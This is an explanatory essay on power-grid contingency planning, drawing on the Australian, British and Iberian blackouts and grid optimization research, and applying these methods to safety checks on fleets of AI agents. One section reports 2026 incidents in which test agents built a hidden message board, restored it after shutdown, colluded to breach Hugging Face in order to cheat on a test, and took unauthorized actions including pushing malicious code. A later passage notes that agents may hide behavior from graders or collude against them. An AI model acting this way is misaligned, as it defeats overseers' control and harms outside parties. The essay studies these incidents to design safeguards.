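On the morning of the 2016 blackout, AEMO considered a forecast of gusts up to 120 kilometers per hour and decided not to reclassify any additional events. Shortly before 1 p.m., the forecast rose to 140, but AEMO did not review its decision. It later concluded that a review would have made no difference under the practices of the time. The tornadoes, which nobody had forecast, brought winds of 190 to 260 kilometers per hour. The Australian Energy Regulator found in its *Black System Event Compliance Report* that AEMO had failed to take all reasonable steps to stay informed of abnormal conditions but had not breached its core duties.

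Five days after the blackout, AEMO reclassified the loss of several wind farms at once as a credible contingency. It restricted the farms' output until the owners raised the limits on their dip counters. It also proposed a new kind of reclassification for "type" risk, the danger that a fault in one mass-produced model will disable generators at many sites. AEMO compared the proposal to how the aircraft industry handles a fault in one type of aircraft.

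Great Britain's grid operator prepared for a single cause to disconnect large and small generators together only in bad weather or when it judged the extra protection worth the cost. Ofgem found that this policy left the grid exposed to other faults besides the lightning strike. On the same day, a fault on two circuits near Saltend, in northeast England, could have removed at least 1,600 megawatts.

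Operators can plan for a shared setting only if they know about it. AEMO concluded that correct technical information about connected equipment is critical to security. But requiring owners to disclose their settings may not be enough. Ofgem received information that manufacturers may have built some settings into small generators without the owners' knowledge. National Grid ESO had also relied heavily on Hornsea's own certification that it met the technical rules.

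Tests can reveal what disclosures omit, but a realistic ride-through test on a working grid requires deliberately causing a short circuit, so AEMO mostly checked generators against recordings of real faults. Some European tests subject a single turbine to artificial faults, but as far as AEMO knew, nobody had used them to test many faults in quick succession. The turbines of 2016 would have failed a test with six voltage dips even though they would have passed one with a single dip. AEMO recommended that new standards cover repeated disturbances, but under existing policy the standards would apply only to new generators.

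Changing the settings on existing equipment worked faster. The five wind farms that had tolerated only two dips raised their limits to between 6 and 19. When three severe faults occurred within two seconds on March 3, 2017, those of the five farms that were running all stayed connected. Under the old settings, some turbines would probably have disconnected.

*An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver et al., 2021) described a British program to raise the small generators' threshold from 0.125 to 1 hertz per second for most types. The E3C, a committee of government, industry and the regulator, also called for better compliance tests and models for new and modified generators.

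### Agents built on the same model

Type risk has a close counterpart among AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents on similar models that are vulnerable to the same inputs. The agents may have different jobs and credentials, much as the wind farms had different owners and locations.

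Two incidents in 2026 showed how groups of agents can misbehave together. In the larger one, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference that agents in separate experiments had found one another and built a shared message board. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents exchanged information for about two months and restored the board after engineers shut it down. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cleared the board by July 6 and believed the problem was fixed.

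OpenAI later published a 37-page technical report. It also asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a new board that appeared on July 8. Around 700 of them joined the attack. At the peak, 533 agents were using the board, and over 90 percent of them quickly took part.

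The agents' reasoning suggests why so many joined. They recognized the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but believed it would help the group cheat on the test. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. The Cooperative AI Foundation highlights one agent that justified continuing with the words "peers doing it". OpenAI thinks training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to other agents.

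The 90 percent figure shows how similarly agents may behave once they are in the same situation and can see one another's actions. It doesn't mean that nine in ten agents on these models would join an attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Those that found it were usually already looking for a way to cheat, often because a mistake in the test had given them an impossible task. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened refusals.

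The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller case during its cybersecurity tests. It had given agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Most were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project. One agent also left messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

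The OpenAI incident involved both a common cause and a cascade. The impossible tasks and similar training affected many agents separately, and the message board then spread ideas from one agent to the next. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly distinguishes misbehavior that spreads among agents from misbehavior that a shared environment triggers in all of them. Closing the channel addresses only the spread and leaves in place the conditions that led agents to look for a channel, which may be why a new board appeared within days.

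### Planning for the loss of a whole model

The grid's methods suggest several precautions for AI agents, though no published trial seems to have tested them together. The simplest is to add "every agent on this model fails" to the contingency list, once for each model in use. The checker would then test whether the company could manage without those agents, and whether it could limit the damage if they all kept acting.

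In the earlier purchasing example, a limit of $1,500 on each unreviewed order kept a faulty agent's ten orders within the remaining $15,000 of the budget. If ten such agents ran on the same faulty model, their orders could total $150,000. The company could lower the limit to $150 per order, but a joint cap of $15,000 on unreviewed orders by all ten agents would be better because it would still let one agent place a larger order when the others were idle.

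The company could use reclassification to tighten these limits when a shared failure is more likely, perhaps in the first days after a model update or while many agents have to read the same untrusted document. It could require more reviews or move some of the work to another model until the risk passed, much as AEMO restricted the wind farms until their owners changed the settings.

The checker would need a record of each agent's model version, instructions, tools and automatic limits to recognize a shared cause. A rule that stops an agent after five failed requests looks harmless for one agent, but it could stop the whole fleet if a database briefly fails. Some relevant settings may belong to the model's developer and be unknown to the company, like the manufacturers' settings in Britain.

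Ride-through tests for agents should include repeated problems and involve many agents at once. A company could give a group of agents an impossible task in an isolated copy of its systems, then check whether they report the problem or look for a way around the rules. Impossible tasks played a part in the OpenAI incident, and AISI found that errors in its instructions had made some agents believe their task had no legitimate solution. But AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, so correcting the tasks would not prevent all misbehavior.

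Using several models can also limit a shared failure. If the 100 agents run on two models, 50 on each, and each model has an independent 1 percent chance of a shared fault, the expected number of failed agents is still one. The chance of losing all 100 falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, but the chance of losing at least half rises to about 2 percent. Splitting the agents helps only if those that remain can do the essential work. If all the purchasing agents run on one model and all the coding agents on the other, a single fault will still stop all purchasing or all coding.

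### A checker from a different model family

A gate that runs on the same model as the agents may overlook the mistakes they make. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore recommends that a monitor always use a different model, ideally from a different family (a group of related models, usually from one developer). The foundation says that monitors usually are different models, but that using a different family is less common. It bases this recommendation on an argument about correlated failures, not on measured error rates.

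The important measure of a gate is how often it misses the agents' own errors. Suppose agents take 200 unsafe actions. A gate that runs on the same model as the agents might miss 5 percent of unsafe actions in a general test but 40 percent of the agents' own, because it shares their blind spots. It would let 80 unsafe actions through. A less capable gate from another model family that missed 10 percent in both cases would let through only 20. These rates are invented, but a company could measure the real ones by having people label a sample of its agents' actions and running each candidate gate on the unsafe ones.

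The same reasoning applies to a second gate. If two gates each miss a share m of unsafe actions, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two gates each miss 5 percent of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.25 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, they miss about 1.7 percent, nearly seven times as many. If their misses are perfectly correlated, the second gate catches nothing that the first one missed.

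The 2026 incidents provide some evidence about differences between models, though they involved misconduct by agents, not errors by gates. In the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues found participants running on at least two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal one. Switching to another model from the same developer therefore might not have provided an independent judgment.

AISI's results varied more. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models had no such cases in 44 runs. This suggests the choice of model matters, but the runs were not fully independent because later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. Models from two companies also broke the rules on the same task, so using models from different developers does not guarantee different behavior.

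A gate from a different model family will still be wrong if it reads the same false records as the agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation also warns that if training rewards bad behavior that a model-based grader misses, agents may learn to hide that behavior or even collude against the grader. A company that regularly retrains its agents against a gate could therefore lose the benefit of using a different family.

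Checks that don't use a language model may be more independent. A fixed spending cap, for example, still applies when a model wrongly judges an order to be reasonable. In the AISI incident, ordinary security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and a human maintainer refused to accept the malicious code. AISI cautioned that several attempts failed only narrowly, stopped by vigilant people rather than by a reliable technical barrier.

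## Keeping the check fast enough as agents multiply

A checker that tests failures one at a time runs one test for each part of the system. If it also tests combinations of failures, the number of tests soon becomes unmanageable. A grid with 1,500 components has 1,500 single losses, 1,124,250 pairs and about 561 million triples. The table gives the corresponding counts for 1,000 AI agents. In its last row, each agent can fail in the four ways described earlier (stopping, repeating an action, returning wrong output and pursuing a wrong goal), so each pair has 16 versions and each triple has 64.

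| System | Single failures | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 grid components | 1,500 | 1,124,250 | 561,375,500 |
| 1,000 agents | 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |
| 1,000 agents, four kinds of failure each | 4,000 | 7,992,000 | 10,634,688,000 |

If each grid calculation takes a millisecond, one processor can test all the single losses in 1.5 seconds and all the pairs in 19 minutes, but the triples take six and a half days. Tests on agents would probably be much slower, because the company would have to run the agents in a copy of its systems. If each test took a minute and each agent could fail in only one way, the single failures would take 17 hours, the pairs almost a year and the triples 316 years. With a thousand copies running side by side, the pairs would still take about eight hours.

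The results are useful only if they arrive before the situation changes. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, NERC's standards require grid operators to assess reliability every 30 minutes. A fleet of agents may change much faster. If 1,000 agents each propose one action a minute, and the checker tests every proposal against 1,000 single failures, it must run about 17,000 tests a second. Collecting a minute's proposals and testing them as one plan would reduce this to about 17 a second, but some actions would have to wait up to a minute longer.

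### How grid software saves time

*Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (Aravena, Molzahn and colleagues, 2022) reports that real-time grid calculations have to finish in about 10 minutes. The full equations for alternating current have traditionally taken too long to solve, so operators use linear approximations such as DC power flow.

Linearity also makes combinations easier to test. To simulate the loss of one line, the software imagined an extra transfer T between the line's two ends. To simulate the loss of lines j and k together, it imagines two transfers:

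- fⱼ + hⱼⱼTⱼ + hⱼₖTₖ = Tⱼ
- fₖ + hₖⱼTⱼ + hₖₖTₖ = Tₖ

Here fⱼ and fₖ are the flows before the failure, and hⱼₖ is the share of a transfer between the ends of line k that travels over line j. The software only has to solve two equations with two unknowns instead of solving the whole network again. If the equations have no unique solution, the double loss splits the grid in two, as it does in the triangle when both lines into the city fail.

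The DC approximation leaves out voltages. Holzer, Elbert and colleagues (2024) point out in *GO Competition Challenge 3* that a plan based on it may push voltages past their limits when operators carry it out. Automatic controls normally correct this, but once they have no more room to adjust, equipment can be damaged or failures can cascade.

Screening reduces the number of cases that need a full calculation. *Alternating Methods for Large-Scale AC Optimal Power Flow with Unit Commitment* (2025) uses a very simple screen that keeps the failures of the lines carrying the most power. Like the rankings and fixed lists described earlier, this screen can miss a dangerous case. Ranking has a further drawback for combinations of failures, because the software must score every pair or triple before it can discard any.

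Decomposition divides the problem into a planning part and many separate tests. The planning part proposes a dispatch, and each failed test adds a limit that the next dispatch must meet, such as a + b ≤ 120 in the triangle. The software never has to include limits that no proposed dispatch would break.

Adding limits only when a plan breaks them saves a great deal of work on large grids. PNNL's *Supporting ARPA-E Power Grid Optimization (Final Report)* describes problems with billions of unknowns, of which only a small percentage mattered in the final solution. The method loses nothing if the software tests the final plan against the full list of cases. If it tests only the cases selected by a screen, it will miss any problems in the cases the screen wrongly left out. Aravena and colleagues also note that, with the full nonlinear equations, a 1987 version of this method may never converge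 on an answer.

The separate tests can run on many processors at once. PNNL reports in *Achievements* that it tested one million double failures on the western North American grid in half a minute with 10,240 processor cores. This was 9,871 times as fast as a single core, so speed rose nearly in proportion to the number of cores. *An Augmented Lagrangian Method on GPU for Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes software that uses graphics processors to test failures at least 10 times as fast as a standard program on grids with more than 300 buses. It was especially fast at identifying failures that no plan could withstand.

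Parallel computing doesn't miss any cases, but it can't keep up with the growth in combinations for long. With 1,500 components, there are 499 times as many triples as pairs. At the speed PNNL reported, checking all the triples would take nearly five hours.

### Searching for dangerous combinations directly

Most combinations of failures are harmless, so some researchers try to generate the dangerous ones without listing the rest. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (Mai, Xiao and Weng, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, the kind of AI used in many image generators. The model gradually turns random noise into a list of k failed components, taking the grid's current state into account.

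Training the diffusion model requires examples of severe failures, which take a lot of computation to produce. Mai and colleagues therefore trained a second model on only the intact grid and single failures, and used it to pick out combinations of failures likely to be severe. They then trained the diffusion model on those combinations, giving more weight to the severe cases. In operation, the diffusion model produces a short list of cases, and a full power flow calculation tests each one.

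The operator can choose the length of the list according to the acceptable risk of missing a severe case. The logic is easiest to see if the cases are independent. If each generated case has a probability q of being severe, the chance that B cases include no severe one is

(1 − q)ᴮ

If each case has a 5 percent chance (q) of being a severe combination, checking 59 cases gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding all of them is much harder, and an operator who fixes the first may still be exposed to the others. The chance of finding one also depends on how well the model's training matches the present grid.

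On test grids with 14 to 118 buses, the method found more severe cases than random sampling did with the same number of calculations. But random sampling is easy to beat, and these grids are far smaller than the ones operators run.

### The Grid Optimization Competition

The best public test of these methods on large grids is a series of competitions run by ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research. In Challenge 1, which began in 2018, 27 teams wrote software to find the cheapest dispatch that would survive every listed failure. They had to use the full alternating-current equations instead of the linear ones operators typically use.

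The networks had 500 to 30,000 buses and thousands of contingencies, so the problems had hundreds of millions of variables and constraints. The software had either 10 or 45 minutes to produce a plan, using 144 processor cores meant to represent what a grid operator might have. The final round had 352 problems, 12 of them from real grids.

The winning team, gollnlp, produced the best known solution in 58 percent of cases. In the others, its solutions were on average 0.15 percent worse than the best known one with the 10-minute limit and 0.21 percent worse with the 45-minute limit. Only three teams' programs, including gollnlp's, gave a valid solution every time. The top three teams all used approximation and parallel computing, and decomposed the problem or added failures gradually. They also ranked the contingencies to decide which deserved attention, and had a fallback for calculations that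 failed.

These results show that software can secure a very large grid against a long list of failures in 10 minutes. But each failure on the list was the loss of a single generator, line or transformer. The results were also compared with the best known solution, which may not be the best possible one.

Challenge 3 was harder because the software also had to decide which generators to start and stop over periods of hours or days. At an event in June 2023, the time limits were 10 minutes, two hours and four hours, depending on how far ahead the software had to plan. GO Competition's *Event 3* (2023) reports that no team got a positive score on the largest network, with 23,643 buses, within those limits. The organizers then allowed 72 hours, which produced some positive scores for the shortest planning period but none for the other two.

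*ARPA-E Grid Optimization (GO) Competition Challenge 3* (Elbert, Holzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the final event, about eleven weeks later, had 14 teams and 669 scenarios. By then the teams had improved, and at least one had a scoring solution for all but two scenarios. The winner, from Mississippi State University, had the best solution in about half the scenarios. Two other teams had higher total scores, probably because they did better on some very large problems. An operator might therefore do best to run several programs and use the best plan they produce.

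Holzer and colleagues compared the best solutions with a simplified market that ignored most of the grid's limits. The gap was usually below 10 percent of the total value and often below 1 percent, but it was typically between 10 and 1,000 percent of generation costs, because electricity is worth far more to customers than it costs to produce. The organizers simplified the post-failure test by leaving out voltages, and one team acknowledged paying little attention to contingencies.

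According to PNNL's final report, two US grid operators, MISO and the Southwest Power Pool, now use software that one of the teams, Pearl Street Technologies, developed for the competition's first two challenges.

### Can AI agents find the worst cases?

A language model might find dangerous combinations of failures that a fixed program would miss. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 39-bus grid with 46 lines and transformers. The grid had 1,035 possible pairs of failures, but an agent could run the exact calculation for only 80 before submitting the 20 it considered worst. A pair counted only if the agent had both tested and submitted it.

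The agents could also use two quick rankings, one based on how heavily the lines were loaded before the failure and the other on estimated flows afterward. The researchers compared four language models with simple fixed-rule programs on eight versions of the grid with different loads and generator outputs.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found | Worst pair tested, as a share of the true maximum severity |
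|---|---|---|
| Most heavily loaded lines | 51.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 96.1% |
| Mixture of three rankings | 22.5% | 100% |
| Estimated flows after the failure | 8.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8.1% | 90.3% |
| Random choice | 7.9% | 93.2% |
| Command-R | 1.9% | 95.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.3% | 83.0% |
| Most connected buses | 0% | 35.0% |

The simplest method, testing the pairs whose lines carried the most power, worked best. GPT-5.5 was the best language model, but its results varied widely across versions of the grid. Qwen3.5 apparently just tested the pairs at the top of the list ranked by estimated flow, which was hardly better than choosing at random. Command-R tested 13.1 percent of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit a report, so most of those tests didn't count. None of the language models tried to change the dispatch to reduce the danger, although they had a tool for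 it.

Newer models may do better, and the grid was small and modeled with a simplified DC calculation. The limit of 80 tests was also artificial, since an ordinary computer could calculate all 1,035 pairs almost instantly. Even so, the results are a good reason to compare any AI search with a simple rule before relying on it. They also support using a language model to suggest combinations and an exact calculation to check whether they are dangerous.

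### Which shortcuts would work for agents

Grid software can skip most combinations of outages because engineers know the physical laws, effects are close to linear, and most lines have little influence on distant ones. These conditions hold only partly for a fleet of agents.

For shared resources such as money and storage, we know how the agents' demands combine. They add up, so the checker doesn't need to test combinations. Suppose agent i could spend at most dᵢ dollars before somebody stopped it. The worst loss from any three faulty agents is the sum of the three largest values of dᵢ. With 1,000 agents, sorting these values replaces testing 166 million combinations of three, provided the values are correct.

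A group's capabilities aren't simply the sum of its members' capabilities, but under the assumptions of Spera's theorem, adding an agent never reduces what the group can do. So if all 1,000 agents together can't reach anything forbidden, no smaller group can either, and a single calculation clears every combination. A large fleet would often fail this test, though, because one of its agents can read private data and another can publish. The checker would then have to find which groups are dangerous, and there may be exponentially many.

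Grids don't have this property. If line A–C fails under the cheapest plan for the triangle, line B–C is overloaded, but losing plant A as well would relieve it. So testing the largest combination of failures doesn't cover the smaller ones.

The agents' behavior is the hardest part to predict. No equation gives a language model's response to another agent's failure, and a small change in a message can lead to a completely different action. Two failures together may have effects very different from the sum of their separate effects. For these cases the checker would have to rely on trial runs, the slow tests in the calculation at the start of this section.

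It could still save time if each agent interacts directly with only a few others. If each of the 1,000 agents shares data or resources with only 10 others, 5,000 pairs interact directly, out of 499,500 in total. At most 45,000 triples are linked through such pairs, out of 166 million. But a single database or model that all the agents use would connect every pair. A company that wants a fast check therefore has a reason to limit what its agents share, in addition to the security reasons for keeping their capabilities apart.

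### Central, local and layered checks

Some researchers think a central system can't work at all beyond a certain size. SAGEflex, a project in ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Great Britain expects to connect to its grid over the next decade. Together, these devices could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, traditional central dispatch is infeasible for them because it would require too much computation and communication.

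The alternative is to let the devices' controllers adapt to one another. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the agents all learn by trial and error at the same time, and afterward each can act largely on its own. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, from the research group that leads the project, calls this approach scalable but says that grid operators haven't adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees. Agents that have adapted to one another may behave unpredictably when one of them changes, and training can't cover every situation.

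The project assumes that central dispatch is infeasible but hasn't measured this. The assumption is probably right for millions of small devices, but probably not for a company with a few thousand agents. Google's central system divides chips among thousands of users about once a minute, and the competition's best programs handled 30,000 buses in 10 minutes. For such a company, the resources each test needs and the number of combinations are likely to be bigger obstacles than the number of agents.

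A decentralized safety filter tries to provide a guarantee without a central decision on every action. Each agent has its own filter, which allows only actions from a fixed set. If Aᵢ is the set for agent i, and S is now the set of joint actions that are safe, the designer chooses the sets so that

A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ ⊆ S

Any combination of actions that the agents' sets permit is safe, so the agents can act at the same time without knowing what the others are doing. Approving each agent's actions separately would not otherwise guarantee this. However, each set has to leave room for the worst that all the other agents are allowed to do.

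In the triangle example, the N-1 rule requires a + b ≤ 120. A designer could guarantee this by limiting each plant to 60 megawatts, but the cheapest plan would then cost $10,200 an hour, compared with $9,600 under central dispatch. If plant A were out of service, a central operator could raise plant B to 120 megawatts, for a total of $10,800. The fixed limits would keep plant B at 60, and the total would be $12,600.

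Some limits can't be divided even this well. Suppose two network agents each look after one of the two links to a database, and at least one link must stay up. If the agents can't communicate, one of them must never take its link down, however urgent the repair.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) presents an early method for this kind of filter. It splits a central filter, called a shield, into separate shields for agents that cannot communicate. In several simulated tasks, the agents performed about as well as they did with the central shield. Someone still has to calculate centrally which joint actions are safe, but this happens earlier, before the shield is split. The designer may have to repeat the calculation if an agent joins the fleet or a limit changes.

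More recent work has concentrated on larger numbers of devices. PSAL Oxford lists a 2026 method called GradMAP, which trains large populations of devices to coordinate while accounting for the network's limits and uncertainty. Operators have been waiting for a guarantee that no combination of actions will break those limits, and accounting for them during training is weaker than that.

A layered check falls between these positions, with local checkers supervising small groups of agents and a central checker supervising the groups. With 1,000 agents in 20 groups of 50, the local checkers test 24,500 pairs of agents and the central checker tests 190 pairs of groups, about a twentieth of the original 499,500 pairs in total. No checker individually tests the other 475,000 pairs, whose agents are in different groups. The central checker sees only each group's totals, such as its spending or network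 traffic. It could detect that two groups together would overload a link, but not that an agent in one group had sent private data to an agent in another, unless it also monitored what passed between them.

The central checker could also set the local limits and revise them every few minutes. In the triangle, it would limit plant A to 120 megawatts and plant B to zero, which is the cheapest secure plan. If plant A then shut down, plant B could not start until the next revision, and the city's more expensive plant would cover the shortfall. With a revision every five minutes, the delay would cost at most $300. This arrangement would let AI agents act quickly between revisions, though no published trial seems to have tested it on a fleet of them. The limits would be safe only while the conditions they were based on lasted, so the checker would also need a fast way to withdraw them.

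## Checking for side effects between controls: the Iberian blackout of 2025

Even a fast check can miss a danger if it tests the wrong quantity. The grid calculations described so far mostly predict how much power each line will carry. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because voltages rose too high, while many lines were carrying less power than before. Half an hour earlier, the operators had begun responding to a different problem, and several of their remedies raised the voltage.

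ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. The panel published its final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the blackout was the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years and the first of its kind.

### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Motors can stall if it falls too low, and insulation can be damaged if it rises too high. Automatic protection disconnects equipment before high voltage damages it. Unlike frequency, voltage differs from place to place, so operators have to control it locally.

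They do so mainly through reactive power. On an alternating-current grid, the current reverses direction many times a second. The magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines take in energy during part of each cycle and return it moments later. The electric fields around the lines take in energy while the magnetic fields return it, and vice versa. Reactive power, measured in megavars, is the size of this exchange. It delivers no net energy, but it affects voltage. By convention, electric fields produce reactive power and magnetic fields absorb it. If an area produces more than it absorbs, its voltage rises.

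A power line does both. Its electric field depends on the voltage and its magnetic field on the current, so its net production is roughly

Q = BV² − X(P/V)²

where V is the voltage in kilovolts, P is the power on the line in megawatts, and B and X are properties of the line. Suppose a 400-kilovolt line produces 120 megavars through its electric field, and X is 60 ohms. When the line carries 800 megawatts, it absorbs 240 megavars, twice what it produces. At 400 megawatts it absorbs only 60, because absorption depends on the square of the current. Halving the flow therefore turns the line from a net absorber of 120 megavars into a net producer of 60, and something nearby has to absorb the extra 180 or the voltage will rise.

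In a check of line loading, this would look like an improvement, since the line is now further from its rating. The DC approximation leaves out voltages, so it can't show the problem. Higher demand can make a grid safer in this respect. According to *INFORME DE RECOMENDACIONES Y MEDIDAS PROPUESTAS A RAÍZ DEL INCIDENTE ELÉCTRICO* (2026), a report by Spain's energy regulator, CNMC, more demand would have loaded the lines and made voltages more stable, especially around midday, when solar output is highest.

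Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Conventional power plants can also absorb or produce reactive power as the voltage changes. Most Spanish wind and solar plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their output. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant producing 500 megawatts absorbs about 102 megavars. If it cuts its output to 300 megawatts, it absorbs only about 61 megavars, regardless of the voltage.

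### Remedies for an oscillation

*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by Spain's system operator, Red Eléctrica, has the most detailed public timeline of the final half hour. At 12:03 p.m., power flows and voltages began to swing up and down about 0.6 times a second, and they continued for almost five minutes. Such oscillations can grow until parts of a grid separate, so operators try to damp them, or make them die away. Red Eléctrica traced this one to a solar plant in the southwestern province of Badajoz and suspected a fault in the plant's controls. At 12:19, a slower oscillation began, of a type that involves grids across Europe.

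The Spanish and French operators responded according to a protocol they had agreed on in advance. The table lists the main measures, along with the reactors that Red Eléctrica disconnected because the oscillations had lowered the voltage.

| Measure | Purpose | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect transmission lines | Damp the oscillations | The added lines produced reactive power, and each line carried less |
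| Cut exports to France and Portugal | Damp the oscillations | Long lines from the south carried less power and absorbed less reactive power |
| Switch the direct-current link with France to constant power | Damp the oscillations | The link kept sending 1,000 megawatts to France after Spain began to run short |
| Disconnect shunt reactors | Correct low voltage | The grid lost absorption that it needed minutes later |

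Cutting exports had another side effect. To reduce generation, Spain's balancing system accepts the cheapest offers, treating the whole country as a single point and applying no voltage limit. On that day, the cheapest offers came mostly from solar plants in the south. Because their power factor was fixed, these plants absorbed less reactive power as they produced less.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) says that the measures damped the oscillations and that voltages rose but stayed within the operating range. EPRI, a nonprofit research institute for the power industry, was more skeptical in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for. EPRI estimated from recordings at 74 points on the grid that damping was close to zero during the oscillations. It argued that the operators had treated only the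 symptoms, since the oscillations kept returning.

Red Eléctrica's own account gives some support to this view, at least for the first oscillation. The company says that the swings stopped when the solar plant stabilized, so the remedies may have done less to stop them than their timing suggests. EPRI was less certain that the plant was the source, since the plants themselves had no high-resolution recorders.

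By 12:22 voltages were rising across Spain, and Red Eléctrica began reconnecting reactors. It also decided to start a gas plant in Andalusia to help control voltage in the south. The plant needed an hour and a half to start and would have been ready at 2:00 p.m.

### Twenty seconds

Shortly after 12:32, exports to France began to fall from about 1,500 megawatts. Solar and wind plants were reducing their output to match new schedules, and many small generators had also stopped producing. As the lines carried less power, the voltage rose steadily for almost a minute.

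At 12:32:57 a transformer in the province of Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of wind and solar power. The plants behind the transformer had also been absorbing 165 megavars, so the voltage rose further. At 12:33:16 another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz. About a second later, 928 megawatts followed in five provinces. In total, the grid lost 2,010 megawatts in about 20 seconds.

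Each disconnection raised the voltage and triggered more disconnections. The lost generation also made the frequency fall, and automatic load shedding began disconnecting pumps and then customers. Shedding load in time might have prevented the collapse in the 2003 blackout, but in Iberia it reduced the load on the lines and so added to the overvoltage. Enlit World reported that a Spanish government committee had concluded that load shedding may have contributed to the voltage surge. The lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21, and the Spanish grid collapsed three seconds later.

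The voltage problem was too brief to count as a separate incident under European rules. According to a chapter of the panel's report, reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above its reference level for 16 seconds, while the rules count only violations longer than 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations did not meet any of the incident criteria either.

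### Plants that followed the rules and plants that didn't

The panel found that some equipment had broken its requirements, but also that some requirements were too weak for the grid's needs.

| Equipment | Requirement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants | Keep a fixed power factor | Plants that complied still couldn't respond to voltage |
| Conventional plants | Match a reactive-power reference at least 75 percent of the time | Some fell short, and the rule did not specify how quickly they had to respond |
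| Overvoltage protection | Stay connected up to set voltages for set times | Many settings diverged from the rules or did not suit the grid's needs |

The renewable plants were passive mostly because of regulation. A presentation by EPRI (2025) notes that Spain had for many years required them to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability. Red Eléctrica found that the plants also failed to meet the weaker rule, a required power factor, in about 22 percent of cases, mainly when their output was low.

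EPRI explains that Spain judges compliance with the 75 percent rule for conventional plants from readings taken every five minutes over an hour. A plant can therefore miss three of the 12 readings and still comply, even if those readings cover the 15 minutes when the grid most needs its help. The panel also found that a plant faced no economic consequence for falling short.

The Granada disconnection shows how a plant can detect a dangerous voltage that the system operator can't see. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), overvoltage protection disconnected the transformer while the voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts. Red Eléctrica called the disconnection incorrect because that voltage was well within the permitted range. It inferred that the voltage was too high on the transformer's other side, in the local network that collects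 power from several plants.

A transformer's voltage ratio can be adjusted in steps, but the first step typically takes 10 to 60 seconds, according to EPRI. Suppose the ratio keeps the local network at 230 kilovolts when the main grid is at 385. If the main grid rises to 418 before the ratio changes, the local network reaches about 250 kilovolts. Protection set to act at 245 would then disconnect the plants, even though nothing looked wrong where they joined the main grid. The oscillations had first lowered the voltage, so transformers may have adjusted to the lower voltage and then been slow to adjust back.

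### A gap of five kilovolts

Spain allowed its main network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with a usual limit of 420 in Portugal and most of Europe. Generators had to withstand 440 kilovolts for at least an hour. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* says they were allowed to switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on the rule that applied. The highest voltage Spain permitted was therefore at most five kilovolts below the level at which plants might disconnect, and sometimes equal to it.

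Instruments aren't accurate enough for such a small gap. Red Eléctrica says protection settings need a margin above the required voltage to allow for measurement errors, typically more than 2 percent. At 435 kilovolts, 2 percent is almost nine kilovolts. Some plants had left no such margin, and others disconnected before the voltage reached the required level.

The gap also left little time to react. If voltage can rise at a rate r and the operator needs time τ to correct it, the margin must be at least rτ. EPRI found that voltages on the main network had sometimes risen by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds. At that rate, voltage rises five kilovolts in 10 seconds. Operators in the Spanish control room had to decide to connect a reactor and then switch it by hand. According to the panel, the reactors in use at 12:32 made up about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity, and the operators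 could not connect the rest in time. In France, about half of the equivalent equipment switches automatically, according to EPRI.

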